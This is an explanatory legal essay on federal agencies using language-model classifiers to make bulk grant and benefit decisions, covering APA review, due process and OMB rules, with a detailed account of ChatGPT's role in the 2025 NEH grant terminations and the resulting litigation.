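# AI-generated bulk determinations and the legal standard of reasoned agency action

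## What a bulk determination is and what the law asks of it

A bulk determination is a decision that a government agency makes for many people or organisations at once by applying the same procedure to every file. Agencies have made them for decades, usually with computer programs that compare an income or a date with a limit. They can now also have the files sorted by a large language model, a system like the one behind ChatGPT that produces text in response to written instructions. An official then ends a grant, refuses a benefit or revokes a status for everyone the model flagged. United States law lets agencies decide many cases quickly, but it requires them to give reasons that a court can follow and, where a decision takes away something a person has a legal right to, to let that person respond. Whether a decision that starts from a model's output can meet those requirements depends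 on what the agency does before and after the model runs.

### From file to letter

In an invented example, a federal agency pays yearly grants to 3,000 rural van services. Congress limited the money to services that mainly carry older or disabled passengers, and this legal test is the criterion. A new director wants to know which recipients still qualify, and an employee has a week to find out. The employee exports each recipient's latest annual report, which is the file. The employee then writes the prompt, an instruction sent to the model with every file: "Does this organisation mainly carry older or disabled passengers? Answer yes or no and explain in one sentence."

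One report comes from a service that drives people to dialysis. Its text covers routes, fuel costs and missed appointments, but the passengers' ages are in a table at the back that the export left out. The model returns "No", followed by "The report describes general medical transport and does not mention older or disabled passengers." "No" is the label, the category that the model assigns to the file. The sentence after it is the generated rationale, the text that the model produces to justify the label. The employee runs the other 2,999 files, filters the spreadsheet for "No" and merges 412 names into a letter that leaves out the rationale and reads, "Your award no longer meets program requirements and will end in 30 days."

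A language-model classifier is a large language model that a written prompt directs to assign each text one of a few labels. Much of its appeal is that the employee needed no programmer and no past decisions to train it on. The model calculates from the prompt and the file which words are likely to come next, and writes them out one after another. It produces both the label and the rationale this way, so the rationale is a second output and does not directly show the calculation behind the label. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay on judicial review, concludes that an agency that asks a model for its reasons has no guarantee that the answer gives the actual ones.

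Older automation would have handled the van services differently. A person writes a fixed rule, such as "end the award below 50 percent", and the computer applies it identically to every record of structured data, such as a database field for the share of passengers over 60. Anyone who doubts a result can look up the number and repeat the comparison. Such systems can still do serious harm. According to The Regulatory Review, Arkansas hired a company in 2016 to automate the assessment of disabled patients' needs, and the resulting algorithm cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", an absurd error but one a lawyer can identify.

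A classifier's result is harder to trace to a specific step. The input is prose, the rule is a sentence in ordinary English, and the model interprets both. Two van services with the same passengers can receive different labels because their managers write differently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) similarly notes that administrators can trace an unexpected database result step by step, but may struggle to explain or reproduce an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) draws its regulatory line in roughly the same place, excluding from its definition of AI any system whose behaviour follows only from rules that humans defined.

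Federal agencies already use software to screen files in this way, though their public descriptions rarely reveal what an official does with a flag once the software has raised it:

- The Environmental Protection Agency has the plainest example of a prompt-based classifier. Willson (2025), in *EPA taps AI to assess whether earmarked projects meet Trump priorities*, described an "AI Prompt for EO Compliance" with which staff flag phrases such as "climate crisis" in proposals for water projects that Congress has approved.
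- The Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists two tools in the department's public inventory that look for job descriptions and grants in conflict with the president's executive orders on diversity programmes. FedScoop, a news outlet on government technology, found that both entries name Palantir as the vendor.
- The Labor Department's Employment and Training Administration automates its review of grant documents with a tool that identifies anomalies, delays and compliance issues, according to the inventory entry that FedScoop cites.
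- The Department of Housing and Urban Development planned to launch a tool by 30 September 2026 that would collect the invoice or contract behind every payment a grant recipient makes. The department sends out about $77 billion a year and had tried the tool on ten recipients. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) found no matching entry in its inventory.

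Not every new system is a language-model classifier. In May 2026 the same children's agency offered states $6 million to pilot predictive analytics in child welfare, using case data to estimate risk (ACF, 2026). But language models are spreading quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 32 uses of generative AI at eleven selected agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later (*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, 2025).

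### Rules and case decisions

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets default procedures for federal agencies and authorises courts to review what agencies do. It divides agency decisions into rules and orders. A rule is a statement, usually a general one, that has future effect and carries out or prescribes law or policy. For example, a regulation on who may receive van grants is a rule. An order is the final disposition of a particular matter, such as a letter ending one service's grant, and an agency reaches it through adjudication.

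An agency that makes a rule must normally publish a proposal, take comments and explain the result, but Congress exempted matters relating to grants, benefits, loans and contracts from these requirements. The APA requires a trial-type hearing in an adjudication only where another statute calls for a hearing on the record. Most case decisions don't meet that condition, and Congress required little for them beyond prompt notice when an agency denies a written request, usually with a brief statement of the grounds.

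A bulk determination has features of both a rule and an order. The employee's prompt works like a rule because it fixes one reading of the criterion for 3,000 recipients, though nobody outside the agency has seen it or commented on it. The 412 letters are orders, each ending a particular award on its own facts. The APA requires the agency to give reasons whether it defends the run as policy or as a set of case decisions. An agency may be tempted to switch between the two, calling the run policy when a recipient complains about the facts and a set of case decisions when a critic complains about the policy.

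The form also affects what a recipient can challenge. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that courts acting under the APA review only "final agency action" and do not hear challenges to the general operation of a programme or to matters that the law commits to an agency's discretion. The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final when it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A label in a spreadsheet ordinarily does neither, so the van service sues over its letter, and the classifier comes into the case as part of the explanation for that letter.

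### The test of *State Farm*

Courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise ...". The leading interpretation of those words comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the government withdrew a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. Officials reasoned that manufacturers would mostly install automatic belts that owners could detach, and that many owners would detach them. All nine justices agreed that the withdrawal was arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags, which would have avoided the problem of detachable belts.

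The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its action, including a "rational connection between the facts found ...". It then listed the ways in which an agency normally fails, and the van-service run could fall into any of them:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Congress asked who rides in the vans, and the label may have followed the vocabulary of the report.
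- The agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. Nobody looked at the table of passengers' ages.
- The agency offered an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it. The letter denies that the service qualifies, while the agency's own files show that it does.
- The explanation is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor expertise can account for it. No one who knows dialysis transport would doubt that many of its passengers are old or disabled.

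The review is narrow. A court may not substitute its judgment for the agency's, and it will uphold a poorly written decision if it can reasonably discern how the agency reached it. But the court may not supply a reason the agency never gave, and a related rule bars the agency's lawyers from offering reasons after the fact. A terse letter can therefore be upheld if the file shows how someone got from the facts to the result. If the file holds only "No" and a generated sentence, the judge has to ask whether that sentence was ever the agency's reason.

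*State Farm* concerned a rule, but the same standard governs case decisions and the methods agencies use to reach them. *Judulang v. Holder* (2011) is the closer precedent for a bulk procedure. The immigration appeals board had decided which long-term residents could ask for relief from deportation by comparing two lists of offences in the statute. That comparison had no bearing on a person's fitness to stay, and a unanimous Court struck the method down. The government argued that the method saved time and money, but the justices answered that cheapness alone could not justify an arbitrary policy, because if it could, the board could decide by flipping coins. Consistency did not justify the method either, and it would not justify a classifier that applies the wrong test evenly to 3,000 files.

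The Regulatory Review's essay goes further and doubts that an agency relying on AI can ever show that it met the test, because the agency cannot know which factors affected a model's output. Commercial models are trained on social media and other material full of considerations that officials may not use, and vendors' licence terms often keep the training data secret. One objection is that judges cannot know what officials were thinking either, so they review the procedure instead. The essay replies that agencies must rely on human decision-makers but need not use AI, and that officials swear an oath and have civil service and whistleblower protections that encourage candour.

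That argument is strongest where the label is the whole basis for the decision. It is much weaker where an official checks the file and adopts a reason that the documents support, because under *State Farm* a court examines what the agency relied on and how it explained itself, and a judge can test such a reason without knowing how the model works. An agency can also measure how often the labels agree with careful human readings. The essay gives little weight to either point, perhaps because it is mainly about rulemaking, where a model's contribution may be harder to isolate than a yes-or-no label.

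### Due process

The second source of duty is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. Property can include government benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off a family's welfare payments, and in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) it limited the protection to people with a legitimate claim of entitlement, so hoping to receive a discretionary award is not enough. Where the protection applies, the person must have notice and a chance to respond, and courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the private interest, the risk of error and the government's burden. These duties apply to decisions about particular people on their particular facts; a general law that affects everyone alike gives no one a right to a hearing. The van service would have to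 show that its award conferred an entitlement while it lasted, which is harder for a grant recipient than for someone on a disability pension. Due process and the APA also address different faults, since an agency can give a rational explanation to someone it never allowed to reply, or hold a proper hearing and then decide for no good reason.

### The budget office's minimum practices

The APA and the Constitution do not mention AI, but the executive branch's own instructions do. On 3 April 2025 OMB sent all departments and agencies memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum. It urges faster adoption and sets conditions for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact, with or without human oversight, when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant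 effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing, employment and other programmes, or access to critical government resources. OMB presumes that certain listed uses meet this definition, including deciding continued eligibility for benefits, screening job applicants and assessing the risk of foreign nationals who seek entry. The list does not name grants, so an agency using AI to end them has to apply the general definition.

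For each high-impact use the agency must:

1. test the system before deployment in ways that reflect real conditions, and, if the vendor withholds the code and data, query the service and observe its outputs;
2. complete an impact assessment that covers purpose, data quality, effects on rights and costs, with comments from an independent reviewer and the signature of the person who accepts the risk;
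3. monitor performance and adverse effects after deployment, with periodic human review;
4. train and assess the people who operate the system;
5. provide human oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give affected individuals timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate";
7. let users and the public submit feedback.

Agencies had 365 days to document these practices. After that, OMB required them to stop using any high-impact tool that did not comply. The van-service run would almost certainly qualify as high-impact, because only the label separated the 412 from the rest. The run also skipped nearly all of the practices.

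Limited pilots are exempt from these conditions if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and that officer may waive a requirement that would raise risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. OMB also states that the memorandum does not create rights or obligations for the public, so a recipient whose grant ended after an untested run cannot sue directly to enforce the testing requirement. A challenger can still use the memorandum as evidence of what the government regarded as basic care, and an agency that ignored it will find it harder to defend its procedure as reasoned.

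### The April 2026 deadline and after

Agencies' 2025 inventories listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, of which 445, or 12.3 percent, were labeled high-impact. Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the 445, according to Government Executive (2026). Brookings found that over 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that compliance with the 3 April 2026 deadline varied widely. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Labor Department reported full compliance, with one high-impact use. The State Department had two high-impact uses, and its inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either. The Energy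 Department relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

Relabelling deserves more attention than lateness because it depends on the phrase "principal basis". Brookings matched inventory entries across two years and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the high-risk category, more than half on the ground that the AI was not a principal basis for any decision. Another 110 uses were in a new class, "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In that article, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the definition "extremely narrow", and Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies,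 proposed asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Friedler's test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover ordinary document search. OMB's test lets each agency judge how much its own staff rely on the AI's label, and the agency has a strong incentive to understate that reliance.

Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, posted its updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller identification tool without giving a reason and erased the safeguard entries it had filled in. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) returned a licence-plate tool to pilot status, although it had become operational in September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields too. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score",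 which had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. By October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) had concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and ICE had failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

Other agencies had not finished the work by autumn. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in April, and in September its inspector general called for better classification of them (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five AI use cases at the Internal Revenue Service and found testing documents for one. Managers replied that staff had done the data checks but had not made documenting them a priority (FedScoop, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*,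 2026). The service promised impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses as of November 2026, seven months after the deadline. The managers may well be right that staff did the checks, but an undocumented test is of little help in court, where the judge reviews the record the agency made at the time.

FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that an August 2026 memo from the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants are probably not high-impact, even though OMB lists pre-employment screening among its presumed high-impact uses. An agency that follows this advice and then rejects thousands of applicants based on a model's labels would comply with the government's internal policy but would still have to justify the rejections under *State Farm*.

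The lawfulness of a bulk determination therefore depends on several questions, and an agency can get most of them right and still lose on one. It may let a model make a judgment that the law reserves to an official, or ask the model a question that doesn't match the legal criterion. It may never find out how often the labels are wrong. Its reviewers may approve whatever the model returns, and its letters may give reasons that nobody acted on. Recipients may have no real way to reply, and the agency may keep no record that would let a judge reconstruct what happened. In the van-service run, rewording the prompt would not have restored the missing table, and restoring the table would not have fixed the uninformative letter sent to 412 recipients.

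## The 2025 humanities grant terminations, from prompt to judgment

In April 2025 the federal government ended more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants to scholars, museums, libraries and universities, worth over $100 million in total. Two officials from outside the agency chose which grants to end, partly based on yes-or-no answers from ChatGPT. Recipients sued, and their lawyers obtained the prompt, spreadsheets, internal emails and sworn testimony, which document the process almost from start to finish. The fullest account is Judge Colleen McMahon's opinion of 7 May 2026 in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. She ruled for the recipients because the terminations violated the Constitution and because the people who ordered them had no authority to do so. She did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary and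 capricious.

### The endowment before the terminations

Congress created the endowment in 1965 and put a chairperson in charge of its grants. For all but the smallest grants, the chairperson must normally wait for a recommendation from the National Council on the Humanities before approving or rejecting an application. The council consists of the chairperson and 26 private citizens. Outside experts read the applications first. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' proposed *Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the agency recruits over 1,000 of them a year to sit on more than 200 panels. The purposes Congress set for the money include work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage". Congress also told the chairperson to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented.

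The agency almost never terminated grants. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for roughly two decades and served as acting chairman, could recall only "a couple" of cases. In those cases, the recipient had broken the terms of the award.

Three executive orders in early 2025 changed the agency's instructions. Two, dated 20 January, directed agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and for environmental justice, and to stop funding "gender ideology". The third, dated 26 February, gave agency heads 30 days to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit the president had set up to cut spending. All three required agencies to act only as far as the law allowed.

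### Staff ratings, keywords and a prompt

The endowment's own staff did the first review, rating each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable according to how closely it related to the subjects in the executive orders. Michael McDonald, then the acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to identify grants for possible termination. These staff knew the programmes, and their ratings did not by themselves end any grants.

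On 12 March two DOGE staffers, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for terms on a list headed "Detection Codes", which included "Tribal", "Immigrants", "Equality", "Citizenship", "Melting Pot" and "Gay". He had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The "Craziest Grants" included a virtual-reality project about Indigenous knowledge and culture at Mesa Verde National Park. In his deposition, Fox admitted that the two headings were subjective. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, points out in *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* that the list did not include "white" or "heterosexual".

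A keyword search is crude, but anyone can rerun it and see which word flagged which project. Fox's next step was harder to check. He gave ChatGPT the descriptions of grants that the endowment's staff had marked "not applicable" because they found them unrelated to the executive orders. He testified that he was looking for additional grants to terminate.

The prompt began with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", followed by instructions to reply factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then giving a brief explanation. The judge cited 1,162 spreadsheet rows for the prompt. Fox did not define DEI and conceded that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

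The prompt's wording mattered more than the choice of tool. "Relate at all" sets the lowest possible threshold, looser than the executive order, which targeted DEI programmes and grantees paid to provide or advance them. A history of a minority community can loosely relate to DEI without being a DEI programme. The yes-or-no format did not allow "unclear" as an answer, and labels of this kind can change when someone rewords the question slightly.

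ChatGPT's only input on each project was the short description in one column of the endowment's spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at that column, the size of the grant and whether any money remained unspent. Asked whether they had consulted the applications or other outside sources, he answered, "We did not." He thought the descriptions were thorough. No one reviewed the files more closely, though short summaries can be a reasonable way to choose which ones need closer review.

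### What came back

McMahon set out a series of labels that, in her view, bore no discernible relationship to any coherent understanding of DEI. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for each of these four projects:

| Project | What the grant was for | From the generated rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Whaling Museum and Education Center | An exhibition in a pavilion housing a full-size whale skeleton | "create an inclusive and impactful experience" |
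| Boston Symphony Orchestra | Digitising radio recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | "sharing valuable cultural heritage" |
| Historic Albany Foundation | Restoring the city's oldest surviving building from the Dutch colonial period | "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" |
| *How the City Became Plastic* | A history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes | "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics" |

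These rationales have different flaws. The museum's description included the promise of an "inclusive" visitor experience, and the model seems to have matched that word. The Boston and Albany rationales treat heritage preservation as DEI, a definition that would cover much of the work Congress founded the endowment to do. The plastics rationale is a fair summary of the project, but its only connection to DEI is a hashtag at the end. It is also about 175 characters long, which exceeds the length limit.

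McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. That is possible but untested. A simpler explanation is the prompt's wording, since almost any cultural project relates to diversity or inclusion "at all". Nobody measured how often the labels were wrong, and McMahon's examples cannot be used to estimate an error rate because she chose them for their incoherence.

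Other labels resulted from the criterion, not from misreadings in that sense. ChatGPT flagged *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, because it would amplify "marginalized voices". Fox defended that answer under oath and called the film "inherently related to DEI". A careful human reader who applied Fox's idea of DEI would probably have flagged it too, so a better model would not have fixed the problem.

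Projects on related subjects were also treated differently. DOGE added a Holocaust education programme at Seton Hall University to the cancellation list, while a study of Jewish federation records from 1916 to 1999 stayed on the list of grants to keep. McDonald, whose name went on the termination letters, could not explain why the federation study was kept, or why the reviewers kept a grant for 200 encyclopedia entries on Virginia in the revolutionary era and cancelled others related to inclusiveness.

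### The acting chairman's objections

Fox combined the staff ratings and ChatGPT's answers into final lists that gave each grant a "Yes" or "No" for DEI and a short "DEI Rationale". McDonald received these lists, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written any of the rationales. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate.

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that he and Cavanaugh were under "pressure from the top" and would prefer that McDonald "remain on our side". Cavanaugh admitted in his deposition that neither the White House nor the budget office had applied any such pressure. He called the message a time pressure tactic.

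McDonald replied on 1 April that where the rationale showed that a project had no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding". He had noticed that some of the explanations did not support their labels, though he did not know that a machine had written them. The rationale column was useful to that extent, since bare labels would have given him nothing to object to. But in the same email he conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation.

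Under questioning, McDonald disagreed with several of the labels. One grant was to digitise historical flap books, which have parts that readers lift, from a medical library in Minnesota. The rationale described it as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterised the grant. He also did not think that digitising African-American newspapers from mid-century California was DEI.

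DOGE's lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate", and Wolfson recalled Fox and Cavanaugh making clear that they were targeting any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it involved DEI. For many recipients, the DEI label may therefore have been less a test of the grant than a stated reason for a cancellation that was already likely. McMahon nonetheless found that 1,057 of the grants ended solely because of a perceived link to DEI.

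### One letter for everyone

The recipients learned none of this from the letters that ended their grants. One version, dated 1 April 2025, began "Dear NEH Grantee" and gave several grounds: the grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities", it failed to comply with the award's terms, and the agency was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. The letter added that "exceptional circumstances" made the usual notification process impossible. It did not discuss the recipient's project or mention DEI.

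McMahon found that the terminations did not rest on findings about any recipient's compliance, so the charge of non-compliance was unsupported. The letter also left out the reason given in the spreadsheets, so a recipient would not have known to argue, for example, that a whale skeleton is not DEI.

Fox sent the letters from an email account outside the agency's official system. They carried McDonald's name, though McDonald had not typed the signature and assumed that DOGE had. Brett Bobley, the agency's chief information officer, told one recipient that staff like himself "didn't realize it was happening".

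Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, was three months into a year-long $60,000 fellowship when the endowment terminated it. She alleges that the endowment had required her to take leave from teaching as a condition of the fellowship. Lee Jasperse of the University of Chicago lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society because it depended on $30,000 from the endowment.

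### A record of 27 documents

Three scholarly associations led by the American Council of Learned Societies sued on 1 May 2025. The Authors Guild and seven individual grant recipients followed on 12 May, on behalf of a proposed class of everyone in the same position, and McMahon joined the two cases. On 25 July she granted a preliminary injunction that suspended the terminations for the proposed class and barred the agency from committing the money elsewhere until the final ruling. At that stage she had almost no evidence about how DOGE had chosen which grants to terminate.

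The government filed its administrative record in September and argued that the recipients could not obtain further evidence. In APA suits, courts ordinarily review a decision on the agency's own record. McMahon replied that the case was primarily a First Amendment suit, in which discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, was entirely appropriate.

By December the record held 27 documents, all from the endowment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* counts 23, probably because it omits the four that the government added on 16 December. On 18 December McMahon held that this was not the "whole record" the APA requires, meaning everything the decision-makers considered directly or indirectly. It contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected for termination" and lacked the shared spreadsheet in which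 officials from several agencies had done the work. DOGE's files also belonged in the record because DOGE had helped make the decision.

Four days later, McMahon found in *The Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2025) that the government had not made a good-faith review of the files of everyone involved. She gave the government until 16 January to produce the rest and until 30 January to make four officials available for questioning, according to *The Authors Guild v. NEH* (2026).

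The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which showed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. Neither had appeared in the original 27. The government withheld another 96 documents as privileged, and on 5 February McMahon ordered it to produce those too. In her final opinion, she wrote that the first record had been misrepresented to the court as complete.

Recipients with only an arbitrary-and-capricious claim might have had more trouble getting this evidence, since the judge first allowed discovery because of the constitutional claims. But the December ruling also relied on the APA's whole-record requirement, and that reasoning would apply to any agency that left its prompt out of the record.

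### What the court decided

The plaintiffs requested summary judgment on 6 March 2026 (American Historical Association, *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit*, 2026). A court grants summary judgment without a trial when the facts that matter are not in genuine dispute. The government also requested it, and on 7 May McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds.

McMahon held that DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, because Congress gave authority over the endowment's grants to the chairperson and none to DOGE. The government answered that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had made the decisions. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", and the letters bore his name, but McMahon found his testimony too heavily contradicted by emails from the time to create a genuine dispute. In July 2025 she had thought the plaintiffs unlikely to win on this ground,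 but documents from discovery changed her mind.

This holding does not depend on the use of AI. It would have been the same if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application in full. The objection would not have applied if the acting chairman had studied the same spreadsheet and made up his own mind, even if the labels were poor.

The government also pointed to a regulation that lets an agency end an award that no longer serves its goals or priorities. McMahon noted that the regulation applies only "to the extent authorized by law" and gives DOGE no power. That leaves open how far an agency head could use it to end grants one at a time because priorities have changed. Nobody disputes that a new administration may change priorities for future awards within the limits Congress has set.

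The First Amendment holding concerned viewpoint discrimination, in which the government penalises speech for the opinion it expresses. The government's best argument was that it need not pay for every kind of speech. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), which upheld limits on what federally funded family-planning clinics could do. McMahon distinguished *Rust* because Congress itself had written the limits in that case. Here Congress had told the endowment to support diversity, and DOGE treated diversity as a reason to cancel grants. She also found that the grants funded the recipients' own expression, not a government message.

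The government also argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, and Fox described the model's answers as an "intermediary step". Officials often use rough tools to prepare decisions, and the argument would have had some force if anyone had reviewed the answers, but McMahon found no evidence of meaningful review. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with the model. She wrote that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", since DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

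In answer to the objection that a process that flagged Boston Pops recordings was not sorting consistently by viewpoint, McMahon reasoned that the officials' perception counted, even where it was wrong. She cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which the Supreme Court let a police officer sue over a demotion based on a mistaken belief about his political activity. The government would therefore have lost on the same ground if it had used a classifier that identified DEI projects perfectly, or a team of human readers.

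The third ground was equal protection, which the Fifth Amendment guarantees against the federal government. According to the Clearinghouse, McMahon held that the terminations used explicit classifications by race, sex, religion, ethnicity and similar traits, and that these classifications had no rational relationship to a legitimate government interest. ABC News, in *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), quoted her as finding that DOGE "blatantly used" such characteristics. Some of the evidence came from Fox, who had explained that the slave-labour documentary belonged on the list because it was "specifically focused on Jewish cultures".

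McMahon certified the Authors Guild's class, which let the ruling cover recipients who had never sued. The proposed class included individual grantees and people funded through another organisation's grant, with a separate subclass for those who had lost their awards over DEI. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, ordered it to rescind them and prohibited it from giving the money to anyone else.

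### What became of the arbitrary-and-capricious claim

The judge did not find the terminations arbitrary and capricious, though some press accounts report that she did. The mistake is easy to make because the second page of her opinion lists that charge first among the plaintiffs' arguments, and her remarks about the "utter lack of reasoning" behind many rationales sound like a ruling on it.

Both groups of plaintiffs relied on the APA in 2025. The scholarly associations used it mainly against the wider dismantling of the agency, including its closed programmes and dismissed staff, and McMahon dismissed those claims in July 2025. The Authors Guild's APA claim over the terminations survived. In the same ruling, McMahon found that the class was likely to succeed on that claim, but only insofar as it repeated the First Amendment violation (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New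 York, 2025). She did not hold that the agency had failed to explain itself.

In her December order on the incomplete record, McMahon quoted *State Farm* and wrote that she could not apply its test without the missing materials. By the time they arrived, two emergency orders from the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether her court could hear the claim, suggesting that APA suits over ended grants may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. The Authors Guild conceded that these orders appeared to rule out its APA claim in McMahon's court and preserved the point for appeal. The plaintiffs did not seek summary judgment under the APA.

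McMahon therefore left the claim undecided. She wrote that it would not have added to the relief and that she would await a full Supreme Court decision on which court should hear such claims. So the best-documented use of a language model to end grants has not led to a holding on whether such a process meets the test of reasoned decision-making. If another court reached the question, her findings would be strong evidence for the challenger, since they show that officials skipped the applications, applied a criterion at odds with the statute, and sent letters whose reasons did not match the spreadsheets. That court could adopt or distinguish her findings, but it would have to do the legal analysis itself.

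### The appeal

The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026. The scholarly associations had already appealed in August 2025 against the dismissal of their other claims, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* records that the court refused to expedite that appeal.

In the trial court, the class's lawyers asked McMahon to hold back 15 percent of the grant payments to cover their possible fees. On 5 August she reserved 2.5 percent, partly because the money withheld could not be spent on the work the endowment had approved.

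The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which last updated its docket on 27 August 2026, lists the case as ongoing. The Constitutional Accountability Center says the Second Circuit is considering it and highlights equal protection as the issue. The government can also renew its arguments about free speech, DOGE's role and the proper court. Of the three grounds, the holding on authority is the broadest because it covers every termination, whatever the project's subject. It also depends more than the others on whether a reasonable person could have believed McDonald's testimony that the decision was his.

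## Deciding what may be handed to a model

Before using a model to sort its files, an agency must settle which official has the power to decide and how much of that official's work the model may do. The humanities terminations failed partly because DOGE, not the endowment's chairperson, made the choices. Most agencies will avoid that mistake. A more likely problem is that an official who clearly has the power will sign the letters after reading almost none of the files.

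### The official who decides

American courts met that problem long before computers. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture lowered the rates that market agencies could charge for trading livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies brought fifty suits, alleging that the Secretary had neither read the evidence nor heard the arguments and knew the case only from talking to his staff. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument but had not made the decision. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the agencies were entitled to prove their allegations and, if they did, to have the order set aside. "The one who decides must hear," he wrote, comparing the duty to a judge's.

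Hughes allowed an examiner to take the testimony and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, so long as the officer who makes the findings considers and appraises the evidence behind them. Using a model to search 3,000 van-service reports for passengers' ages and put the relevant passages in front of the director would fit that description fairly well. The agency would fall short if the model's "No" went straight into a mail merge, because nobody would have appraised the evidence.

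The ruling applies to fewer decisions than its best-known sentence suggests. It rested on a statute that required a "full hearing", and Hughes contrasted rate-setting with ordinary executive action. Many grant decisions involve no such hearing. In those cases, a recipient would have to argue from *State Farm* that an agency has not examined the relevant data if nobody there looked at it.

A breach is also hard to prove. In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court voided the 1933 order because the agencies had never had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's case. The Secretary then set rates again for the disputed years, and the trial court let the agencies question him about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), its fourth decision in the dispute, the Supreme Court ruled that he "should never have been subjected to this examination",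 since no one could question a judge that way.

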